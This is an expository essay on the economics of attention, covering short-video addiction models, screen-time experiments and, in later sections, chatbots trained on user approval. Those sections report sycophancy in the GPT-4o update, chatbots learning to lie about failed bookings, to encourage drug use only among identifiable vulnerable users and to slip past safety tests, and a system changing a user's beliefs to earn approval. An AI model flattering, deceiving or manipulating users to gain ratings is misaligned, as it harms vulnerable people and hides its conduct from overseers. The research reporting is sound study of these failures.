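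*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) applies theories of addiction to large-scale data on short-video users and reports severe addiction patterns. It also presents a simulator of their behaviour and uses it to find ways of varying recommendations that reduce addictive use. But it points out that a company could use the same simulator to keep adult users coming back without burning them out.

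The model also assumes the reflective system has a lot of foresight. The user must correctly predict how much a visit will be worth, though she needn't know p or q. If she always expected to leave as soon as she lost interest, she would go on using the feed with p = 0.9, watching 19 videos a session, and each session would be worth −4 to her. The platform would then see no sudden drop in users as a sign that something was wrong.

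Users may also try to train the feed. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies how far ahead they must look for this to work. Suppose an algorithm recommends a tempting item worth 8 to a user because people like her watch such items for longest, although she would prefer another kind, worth 10. If she refuses the tempting item, she gives up 8 now and gains 2 on each later recommendation, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks more than five recommendations ahead. If the tempting item holds her attention twice as long as the other, a button she can press at a loss of 0.2 would reduce this threshold to 3.1 recommendations, because she could show her dislike without having to refuse the item every time. The model assumes that the algorithm already has accurate information about how each type of user behaves. A real platform has to learn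 this, so training it may take more effort.

A more basic objection is that the reflective system may be wrong about what is good for her. Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as her real ones, so the impulsive system's pleasure doesn't count. On the feed with p = 5/6, the five unwanted videos leave her worse off by 5. If each also gave her pleasure worth 1.2 that the reflective system ignored, they would leave her better off by 1, although her behaviour would be exactly the same. The lonely man who was right to scroll in the evening was in a similar position.

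### Platforms that profit from attention

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a benevolent platform to show that good intentions aren't enough. A company paid for each video watched would choose the same feed, with p at 5/6, but would have no reason to change it if a survey showed that users were unhappy. Better data would help a benevolent platform correct its mistake, but would help users of a profit-seeking platform only if unhappy users left or someone else acted on the data.

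Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, study companies that deliberately make a service worse to capture more attention. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but once a user has joined, each extra minute on it is worth more to her than an extra minute on a less addictive one. In one example, a user who spends *a* hours on a service with addictiveness *d* gains 1 − e^(−(*a* − *d*)) from it and loses 0.5 for each hour. She knows all this when she decides what to join. The table gives the results for two amounts of free time.

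| Hours available | One platform | Two platforms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Addictiveness 0, her utility 0.15 | Addictiveness 0.07, her utility 0.11 |
| 1 | Addictiveness 0.31, her utility 0 | Addictiveness 0.16, her utility 0.07 |

If a user has only 0.6 hours available, she would give all of it to a single platform anyway, so the platform gains nothing by being addictive. With two platforms, each becomes addictive to take time from the other. If she has a full hour, a single platform makes itself so addictive that she is barely willing to join. A rival then helps her, because she can threaten to leave one for the other. Competition can therefore make platforms worse when users have little time.

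A legal limit on use could help in this model. If the user with an hour available could spend only 0.69 hours online, a single platform would gain nothing by making its service addictive, and her utility would rise from 0 to 0.15. With two platforms, a limit can reduce addictiveness but never eliminate it. Users wouldn't get the same improvement by limiting themselves, because one person's limit doesn't change how a company designs its service.

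Charging a flat fee instead of selling attention removes a platform's reason to be addictive, but users don't always gain. Suppose a user has one hour, no other use for it, and two platforms to spend it on. Her utility is 0.56 if the services are free and addictive, and 0.48 if they are harmless and charge a fee. When the services are addictive, she gains more by dropping one and spending its time on the other, so each has to offer her a better deal to keep her.

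In Ichihashi and Kim's model, users know what they are joining, but in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025), they don't realise how much the platform knows. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning they seem good for a while, and the platform can tell which ones from data on similar people. If the gloss fades quickly, the platform does better by steering users to good products, so its data help users. If the gloss lasts, the platform profits by selling them glossy products.

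Suppose a product has an even chance of being good, a bad one has an even chance of being glossy, and the gloss lasts almost for ever. A user who has seen no fault in a product for a long time will think it has a two-thirds chance of being good. If a good product is worth 1 to her, she will pay 0.67 for a glossy one that is worth nothing. More choice makes this worse, because a platform with one product has a 25% chance of having a glossy one to offer, while a platform with ten has a 94% chance. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding products can harm users when gloss lasts, if there are already enough products and they all look about equally good at first. This platform does harm because it can tell which products are glossy, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues' platform does harm because it knows too little about its users.

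Advertising can also harm people who are not misled by it. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which some users overestimate how reliable targeted ads are. If they are mistaken enough, a platform that must choose between ads and subscriptions offers a free service with so many ads that better-informed users stay away. The remaining users buy too much of the advertised product, which lets the seller raise its price for everyone. Competition only partly solves the problem, but a tax on digital ad revenue can help.

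The evidence that people dislike the ads themselves is weak. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues cite a nine-year experiment on Facebook in which the harm from ads to the median user was less than 10% of the platform's value to that user. They suggest that ads do more harm through the wider market. An experiment that hides ads from some users would miss any rise in the prices that everyone pays.

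## How much of their screen time do people want?

Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows how a feed could keep people longer than they want to stay, but it doesn't measure how much of people's actual use is unwanted. Economists have tried to measure this by paying people to use their phones less, by letting them limit their own use in advance, and by asking how much money they would accept to leave a platform. The estimates differ, partly because each method compares scrolling with a different alternative.

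### Payments and limits

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) treat addiction as a habit combined with a self-control problem, such as present bias. Economists use "habit" to mean that past use increases the desire for more. In spring 2020, they recruited about 1,900 American adults with Android phones and recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants averaged 153 minutes a day.

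To test for habit, they offered a random quarter of these people $2.50 for every hour cut from their usual use. The offer ran for three weeks, and participants learned of it three weeks before it began.

| Period | Reduction in daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before the payments | 5 minutes |
| Three weeks of payments | 56 minutes |
| Next three weeks | 19 minutes |
| Three weeks after that | 12 minutes |

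People were still using the apps less six weeks after the payments stopped, as one would expect if a habit had weakened. If the money alone had mattered, their use would have gone back to normal when the payments ended.

The first row is a test of foresight, like the one Gruber and Köszegi ran with announced cigarette taxes. Someone who knows that the apps are habit-forming should cut down before the payments start, so that earning them will be easier. According to the model, fully forward-looking people would have cut their use by 16 minutes a day. In the second half of the waiting period, when participants had most reason to prepare, they cut it by about 2. Yet when asked, they correctly predicted that the payments would have a lasting effect. They seem to have known that using the apps was habit-forming but ignored this when deciding whether to pick up the phone.

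To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people had to decide in advance. Using the tool was optional, but 89% set a limit that would have cut their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the final three weeks. Over twelve weeks, access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep it for three weeks, which suggests they expected to lapse without it.

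People can also choose commitments out of confusion, as probably happened among Carrera and colleagues' gym members, but that is less likely here. The phone users kept their limits for weeks, and those who set tighter limits also tended to say they wanted to cut down. But the surveys had guided them through setting limits to match their own ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

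The limits are also harder to interpret than the take-up suggests. If people had kept to them, they would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day. They cut far less, mainly because most versions of the tool let them extend a limit once they reached it, sometimes after a short wait. An extension may be a lapse or a sensible exception for a long video call or a dull train journey, and the records don't show which.

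### From 22 minutes to 31 percent

The best-known figure from the experiment is that self-control problems cause 31% of use on these apps. This comes from combining the two tests in a model:

1. The payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day. At that rate, it would take a price of about $2.68 an hour to reduce use by a full hour.
2. In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. A price of 2.68 × 24.3/60 = $1.09 an hour would have done the same. If the limits removed all temptation, $1.09 is how much more an hour on the apps seems to be worth at the moment of use than it did in advance.
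3. The reductions of 56, 19 and 12 minutes show how fast the habit fades. An extra minute a day in one three-week period leads directly to 0.34 extra minutes in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and so on, which adds up to 0.49.
4. Removing 24.3 minutes of tempted use therefore removes another 0.49 × 24.3 minutes of habit, which removes more habit in turn. In the long run the total is 24.3/(1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153.

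The last step fits the experiment poorly. If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may have lost motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits and to prices. The estimate could also be too low, since the limits may have removed only part of the temptation, and most of the alternative calculations they tried gave larger effects. Unlike the measured 16%, the 31% figure is therefore an extrapolation that could be too high or too low.

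Participants' own opinions give a figure in between. Before the experiment, 42% said they used their phones the right amount, and hardly anyone wanted to use them more. Those who thought they used them too much wanted to cut down by 34% on average, or about a fifth when averaged across the whole group. The question covered all phone use, including maps and email, which few people wanted to reduce.

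People vary widely around these averages. According to the later summary in *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were adults who volunteered in the first months of the pandemic, before short-video feeds spread across most platforms, so the results may not hold for teenagers or for the feeds people use now.

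The loss from unwanted use can be small. Some unwanted minutes are worth almost as much to a person as whatever else she would do, so the loss per hour ranges from zero to $1.09 and averages half of that. For 24.3 minutes a day, it comes to 22 cents, or $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 people would give up for the limits. Allcott and colleagues scale this up to about $20 billion a year for all American users and compare it with estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to the same users. On these figures, people overuse social media but still benefit from having it.

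That conclusion depends on measuring welfare by what people choose in advance. If their choices while scrolling counted too, Bernheim and Rangel's P* would rank neither the longer nor the shorter evening above the other. The $20 billion also excludes any lasting effects of a weaker habit. After a year of lighter use, someone might be calmer, or might miss friends she had lost touch with.

### What happens to people who leave

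Another way to judge is to have people leave a platform and ask them how they feel. In a 2020 trial that Allcott and colleagues use as a comparison, deactivating Facebook for four weeks raised a well-being index by 0.09 standard deviations. That would move someone from the median to about the 54th percentile. The payments to cut phone use had an effect of the same size, mostly because people could concentrate better. They didn't become measurably happier or less anxious.

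Larger experiments before the 2020 American election found slightly smaller effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* compares people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for those who gave up Facebook and by 0.041 for those who gave up Instagram. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35, and the Instagram effect from women under 25. The magazine Reason (2025) points out that the Instagram result is not statistically significant once the researchers allow for the number of outcomes they tested.

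People want a lot of money to give up social media for a few weeks, which is odd because doing so will probably leave them feeling slightly better. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) report that American students asked for an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks and $47 to give up Instagram. They describe these sums as similar to earlier estimates, including those from the 2020 Facebook trial.

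People may mispredict how they will feel, as Loewenstein and colleagues' hungry office workers did. They may also use these platforms for things that a mood index doesn't measure, such as following the news or hearing about a cousin's wedding. In Kahneman's terms, the price reflects decision utility and the index measures something closer to experienced utility, so the two needn't match. The index may also be biased, because participants knew they had left Facebook and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. With effects this small, even a slight bias would matter.

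### Wishing that nobody used it

The price of leaving also depends on who else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, describe an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked each student to value four weeks without a platform under three conditions, and told the students that some of their answers could lead to real payments and real deactivations. These are the average answers of students who used each platform:

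| Offer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves, everyone else stays | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| She leaves, and the other participating students are paid to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students leave, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for the last option. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, even though they would prefer that it didn't exist.

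The average user is $24 worse off when everyone on campus uses TikTok than when nobody does. If she alone quit, she would lose another $55, leaving her $79 worse off. She is therefore right to keep using TikTok as long as everyone else does. An economist who looked only at the $55 would conclude that TikTok makes her better off, because he would be comparing using it with being the only person on campus without it.

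A self-control problem can't explain this pattern by itself. A student who only wanted protection from her own scrolling would accept very little money to leave on her own, or would even pay to do so. Her choices are also consistent, so an analyst doesn't need to drop any of them. The problem is that everyday life never offers her the third option, which the experiment did. Rubinstein and Salant's two players likewise could never choose for both of them.

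Some students may have disliked technology companies, or enjoyed the thought of everyone else putting down their phones. To check this, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which students valued highly even when the offer was for everyone to give them up. The wording of the questions therefore probably didn't produce the result, though this check can't rule out that students disliked TikTok in particular. In the Instagram survey, students put the chance that the mass deactivation would happen at only about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so doubt probably didn't create the effect.

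When asked directly, 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without it, but only 33% of TikTok users said so about TikTok. That is well below the 60% who would have paid for a campus-wide break. Perhaps a month off appeals to people who wouldn't want TikTok gone for good. Only 5% of respondents wished that map apps didn't exist.

Among users who wanted a platform switched off, the most common reason for still using it was fear of missing out. It was the main reason for 76% of them on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. This is hard to reconcile with the deactivation trials. If being left out were as bad as the students feared, people who gave up Facebook or Instagram while their friends stayed should have felt worse, but on average they felt slightly better. One possible explanation is that older Facebook users have less to miss than students do. Students may also overestimate what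 they would miss, and Bursztyn and colleagues allow that misperceptions could play a part. In that case the trap would be largely a false belief, and many students could quit on their own and be glad they did.

### What Twitter's ranking chose and what readers wanted

These experiments measure the value of a whole platform or an hour on it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) looked at single posts. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, share, linger or engage in other ways. In February 2023 the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user questions about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see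 others like it.

Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological set (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets expressed much more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24), and they left readers with a worse opinion of that side. In Twitter's own earlier experiments, the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

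So engagement was a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and in politics it favored posts they said they wanted less. The chronological set already reflects users' choices of whom to follow, so the difference between the two sets comes from the ranking. A list of angry posts that got many replies would be weaker evidence, because some users follow angry people on purpose.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that she most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. There may have been few civil posts by opponents to choose from, since there were only about twenty tweets and half had been picked for engagement. Even so, people's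 considered answers can favour a feed that flatters them, and a stated preference (what someone says she wants when asked) needs as much interpretation as a click does.

### Quick clicks and prejudice

Some clicks take less thought than others. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, argue that people show more prejudice when they act automatically, so an algorithm trained on quick behaviour will learn more prejudice than its users want to express. In their model, the chance that someone clicks on a post from a member of another group is

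1/(1 + e^(−u(1 − b))),

where u is how much she values the post and b is her bias, which is larger when she is acting quickly. For posts from her own group, b is 0.

Suppose a post from her own group is worth 1.5 to her and one from another group is worth 2. She clicks on her own group's post 82% of the time. If she chooses slowly, with a b of 0.1, she clicks on the other group's post 86% of the time, and an algorithm that ranks by clicks puts it on top, as she would want. If she scrolls quickly, with a b of 0.5, she clicks on it only 73% of the time, and the algorithm puts it below her own group's post.

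The algorithm can also spread the bias. It predicts clicks on a new post from clicks on similar ones, so if people pass over some posts by members of a group, it may rank all of that group's posts lower, even for users who have no bias.

To test the idea, Agan and colleagues had people choose films recommended by strangers and randomly varied the strangers' names to suggest different groups. Participants favoured their own group, especially when the researchers rushed them. A recommendation algorithm was more biased when trained on the rushed choices than on the unhurried ones.

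The researchers then audited two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed learned largely from scrolling, which users described as fairly automatic, while People You May Know learned from decisions about whom to befriend, which take more thought. In the United States, News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than users' ratings of those posts would justify. Posts from a user's own group that she rated in the bottom quarter ranked nearly as high as posts from other groups that she rated in the next quarter up. The same happened in India between Hindus and Muslims. The researchers detected no bias in People You May Know in either country.

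The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the audit can't show that speed caused the gap. The laboratory experiment can show an effect of speed, but only for films and strangers, not for friends. Slower thought also doesn't always make people fairer to outsiders. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the share from the other political side fell. People may be ashamed of preferring their own race but comfortable preferring their own party.

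### Habit or addiction?

Many people have digital addiction as Allcott and colleagues define it, but clinicians use the word "addiction" more narrowly. The standard American manual of mental disorders recognises gambling disorder but not addiction to social media. Nautilus reports that the US Surgeon General has compared the effects of excessive use on the brain to those of substance abuse.

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood think that most heavy users have a habit triggered by familiar settings, not an addiction. Nature Asia's *Psychology* (2025) reports that they studied 1,204 American adults, and lists the usual signs of addiction as trouble controlling use, cravings, withdrawal, and continued use despite harm. In Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*, Anderson says that nearly 20% of participants felt addicted to Instagram, but under 2.5% were at risk of addiction on a clinical scale. Anderson and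 Wood acknowledge that media talk of addiction may have inflated even their estimates, ScienceBlog reports.

In Allcott and colleagues' survey, by contrast, 41% of people often or always experienced at least one sign of more severe addiction, such as losing sleep over their phones or trying and failing to cut down. Most of the gap probably comes from how each study counts. The survey counted people with only one sign, which is more common than having several, and it covered all phone use rather than just Instagram. People readily cut down when paid $2.50 an hour, but this doesn't show that their use is habit rather than addiction, because vouchers also help some drug users abstain.

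A low rate of clinical addiction doesn't mean that people want all the time they spend on their phones. Someone can spend 48 minutes a day more than she wants on her phone without craving it or coming to serious harm. The economists' estimate would count those minutes, but a clinical scale would not. The distinction also affects what she should do about it. If notifications and boredom set off her scrolling, she may only need to switch off the notifications or keep the phone in another room. Anderson argues that calling this kind of habit an addiction can make people feel less able to change. But these steps may not be enough for the small group who have most of the clinical signs, and telling them they merely have a bad habit could delay their treatment.

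## Chatbots trained on approval and continued use

A feed's ranking depends mostly on what people do, such as replying or lingering. A chatbot's training can also depend on what people say they like, because developers collect ratings of its answers. A rating is usually closer to a considered judgement than a click is. But people still give it at one moment, often within seconds of reading the answer, and developers treat it as evidence of what people want, much as economists treat a purchase.

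### From a rating to a reward

A chatbot starts as a language model trained to predict text. Developers then show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use many of these choices to train a second program, called a preference model, which scores answers by how likely people are to pick them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now also train on text generated from written principles, but that human feedback is still central.

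The scores usually come from the formula for noisy rationality. Suppose a woman asks whether she was right to shout at her sister. One answer says she was, and the other suggests apologising. If 73% of raters pick the first, it scores higher by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to side with anyone who asks a similar question.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most left values undefined and used preferences as a substitute. Smart and colleagues trace this practice to revealed preference theory and object that the usual methods treat preferences as fixed and the same for everyone.

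The practice also relies on the assumptions that cause trouble with purchases. It assumes that raters notice what matters in each answer, including errors they can't easily check, and that they judge how well the answer will serve the woman rather than how pleasant it is to read. Paid raters also choose on her behalf without knowing her or her sister.

Ratings from users avoid the last problem. The woman herself can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which costs the company nothing and may show what she in particular likes. But she usually sees only one answer, and she rates it before she knows how her sister will react.

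### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April the company responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

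The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a signal can have this effect even if the old ones don't change. Suppose the existing signals give a candid answer 2 points and a flattering one 1 point, while users' ratings give the candid answer 0 and the flattering one 3. If users' ratings count for 30% of the total, the flattering answer wins, with 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 points against 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for the candid one.

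Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update.

The user trial was a poor check because it measured approval, through thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training had made the model better at winning approval, this would have shown up as an improvement.

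The company called its explanation an early assessment, and its post gives no comparison with a version trained without the new signal. The thumbs ratings therefore probably contributed, but this has not been proven. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

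### Why flattery gets good ratings

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had decided that all of these posters were. In 51% of cases, on average, the models told the poster they were not in the wrong.

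The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight rounds. For half of them, the chatbot had instructions to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. For the rest, it had instructions to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified. Compared with the second group, people who talked to the agreeable chatbot

- rated themselves 25% more in the right
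- were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship
- rated the answers 9% higher in quality
- said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot for similar questions.

These people approved of advice that made them less likely to make peace. But the other chatbot was instructed to find fault, so the experiment can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. Some participants may also have been right about their conflicts, which the researchers had chosen because they were ambiguous. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised.

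Participants described the agreeable chatbot as objective and fair about as often as they did the critical one. Someone who rates the agreeable chatbot's advice highly because she thinks it is impartial is acting on a false belief. Bernheim and Rangel would have grounds to doubt her rating, but a preference model gives it the same weight as any other.

### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. They created about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and rarely behaved badly at first.

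| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs | Supporting the user's wish | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user's trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
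| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers reran the therapy case with only 2% of users rewarding this. The chatbot learned to identify those users from how they described themselves and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

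Some invented approval rates show why training favours encouraging only the vulnerable users. Suppose the vulnerable 2% approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of caution 40% of the time, while the others approve of encouragement 10% of the time and of caution 80%. A chatbot that is always cautious gets approval in 79.2% of conversations, and one that always encourages gets 11.6%. One that encourages only the vulnerable users gets 80.2%, so a company watching its average rating would see a rise of one percentage point over constant caution.

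Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the harmful training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Mixing in safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking case, though, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead steered people away from making one, which is harder to catch.

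The simulated users gave the ratings that the researchers expected from vulnerable people, so the experiment can't show how often real people reward harmful answers. It does show that good ratings from the large majority offer little protection to a minority the chatbot can identify.

### What users' ratings catch and what they miss

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar problems among real users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, using data that came mostly from Anthropic. An automated system classified 1.5 million conversations by whether each could leave users with false beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem was a serious risk of false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

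In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations with signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's judgement or sent a message it had written, often with signs of regret.

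Approval therefore carries information about harm, but mainly about harm that people have noticed. OpenAI likewise found that a thumbs-down usually meant something had gone wrong. The man who believes his tonic lowers his blood pressure would give it a thumbs-up whether or not it did.

The high ratings don't show that people preferred the risky answers to safer ones, because nobody knows how they would have rated the alternatives. People who rate conversations may also be unrepresentative of users in general. And as the researchers note, some people may really want to defer to a chatbot, as others defer to a doctor or a priest.

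They also tested whether a preference model would favour risky answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers, had Claude produce up to 32 answers to each, and used a standard preference model to choose among them. Giving it more answers to choose from barely changed the share of risky ones it picked. The model had been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it didn't favour risky answers the way users seemed to favour risky conversations, though it didn't counteract that preference either.

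### Heavy use can mean need, usefulness or dependence

Companies also watch whether people come back. Someone may return to a chatbot because it helps with her work, because she is lonely, or because she finds it hard to stop.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged nearly 28 minutes. At the end, people who had used it more were lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for each person's scores near the start.

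The researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so heavy use may be a result of loneliness as much as a cause. Similarly, people with bad backs take more painkillers because their backs already hurt. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the study helps, but it can't account for loneliness that begins later, as when someone goes through a divorce in the second week and starts talking to the chatbot every night.

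The experiment did assign people to text or voice at random. Those given an expressive, engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those given text. According to OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the engaging voice didn't lead to worse outcomes than text or a neutral voice. This is only weak evidence that extra minutes aren't harmful in themselves, because the difference was under two minutes a day and voice may have had benefits that offset some harm. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

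A companion study by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers on more than 3 million real conversations. Most of the conversations contained no signs of emotional involvement. Even among the heaviest users of voice mode, only a small group showed such signs in a large share of their conversations. This group was also more likely to call ChatGPT a friend.

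These results support the ordinary explanation that most people come back because the chatbot is useful. They also mean a company can't judge the small group by averages across all its users. Usage figures alone can't distinguish a programmer who spends three hours a day with a chatbot from someone who has stopped seeing his friends.

Evidence on companion chatbots is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being, through less contact with people. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites several studies linking companion use to loneliness, but also two in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships,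 and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

Benefit and dependence can also occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but scored higher on problematic use. The chatbot would be a success for this group if judged by loneliness, but a failure if judged by dependence.

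### Liking it less and wanting it more

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for the split between wanting and liking that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction, this time among chatbot users. They altered the internal workings of one model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

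After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Yet people with warm versions said they felt sadder when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points, and this difference widened over the month. They were no less lonely, anxious or depressed than people with cold versions.

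The researchers classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure means little by itself, because they sorted people into four groups by whether each measure rose or fell, and random changes would have put about a quarter in this group. The comparison between versions is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 when they also discussed emotional topics instead of politics.

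Sadness at the end of a conversation is also an imperfect measure of wanting. It rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and people can be sad to lose something that is good for them. But the study gives a clear reason to distrust early ratings. Developers usually collect ratings after single conversations, when warmth is most appealing.

The question people are asked also matters. Participants found the warm versions more likeable but no more helpful, and the warm versions gained no advantage in helpfulness ratings over the month. People's approval may therefore be a fairly reliable guide to whether a chatbot did its job, even when it is a poor guide to whether they should spend their evenings with it.

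### When a system changes the preferences it learns from

Using a warm chatbot for a month also increased people's desire for future AI companionship by about 6 points out of 100, compared with using a cold one. A single conversation had no such effect. A developer who asked users after that month what they wanted would find more demand for warm chatbots, some of it created by the chatbot itself.

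In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whose preferences a system should serve when it can change them. They replace the usual single reward function with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including beliefs, tastes and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

In one of their examples, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would hate this, and he values it at −100. But seeing them turns him into a believer, and a believer values seeing more at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original views. Suppose that showing him nothing is worth 0 to him in either state. Over three days, the system's designers could score its behaviour in three ways:

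| Whose preferences count | Conspiracies every day | No conspiracies | The system's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | Leave him alone |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 | Convert him |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Convert him |

Scoring by Bob's final preferences gives the system the most freedom, because once it has converted him, he approves even of the day it did so. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training on human ratings resembles this, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Scoring each moment by his preferences at that moment resembles training a feed to maximise clicks over time. Bob's initial dislike counts, but two days of enthusiasm outweigh it.

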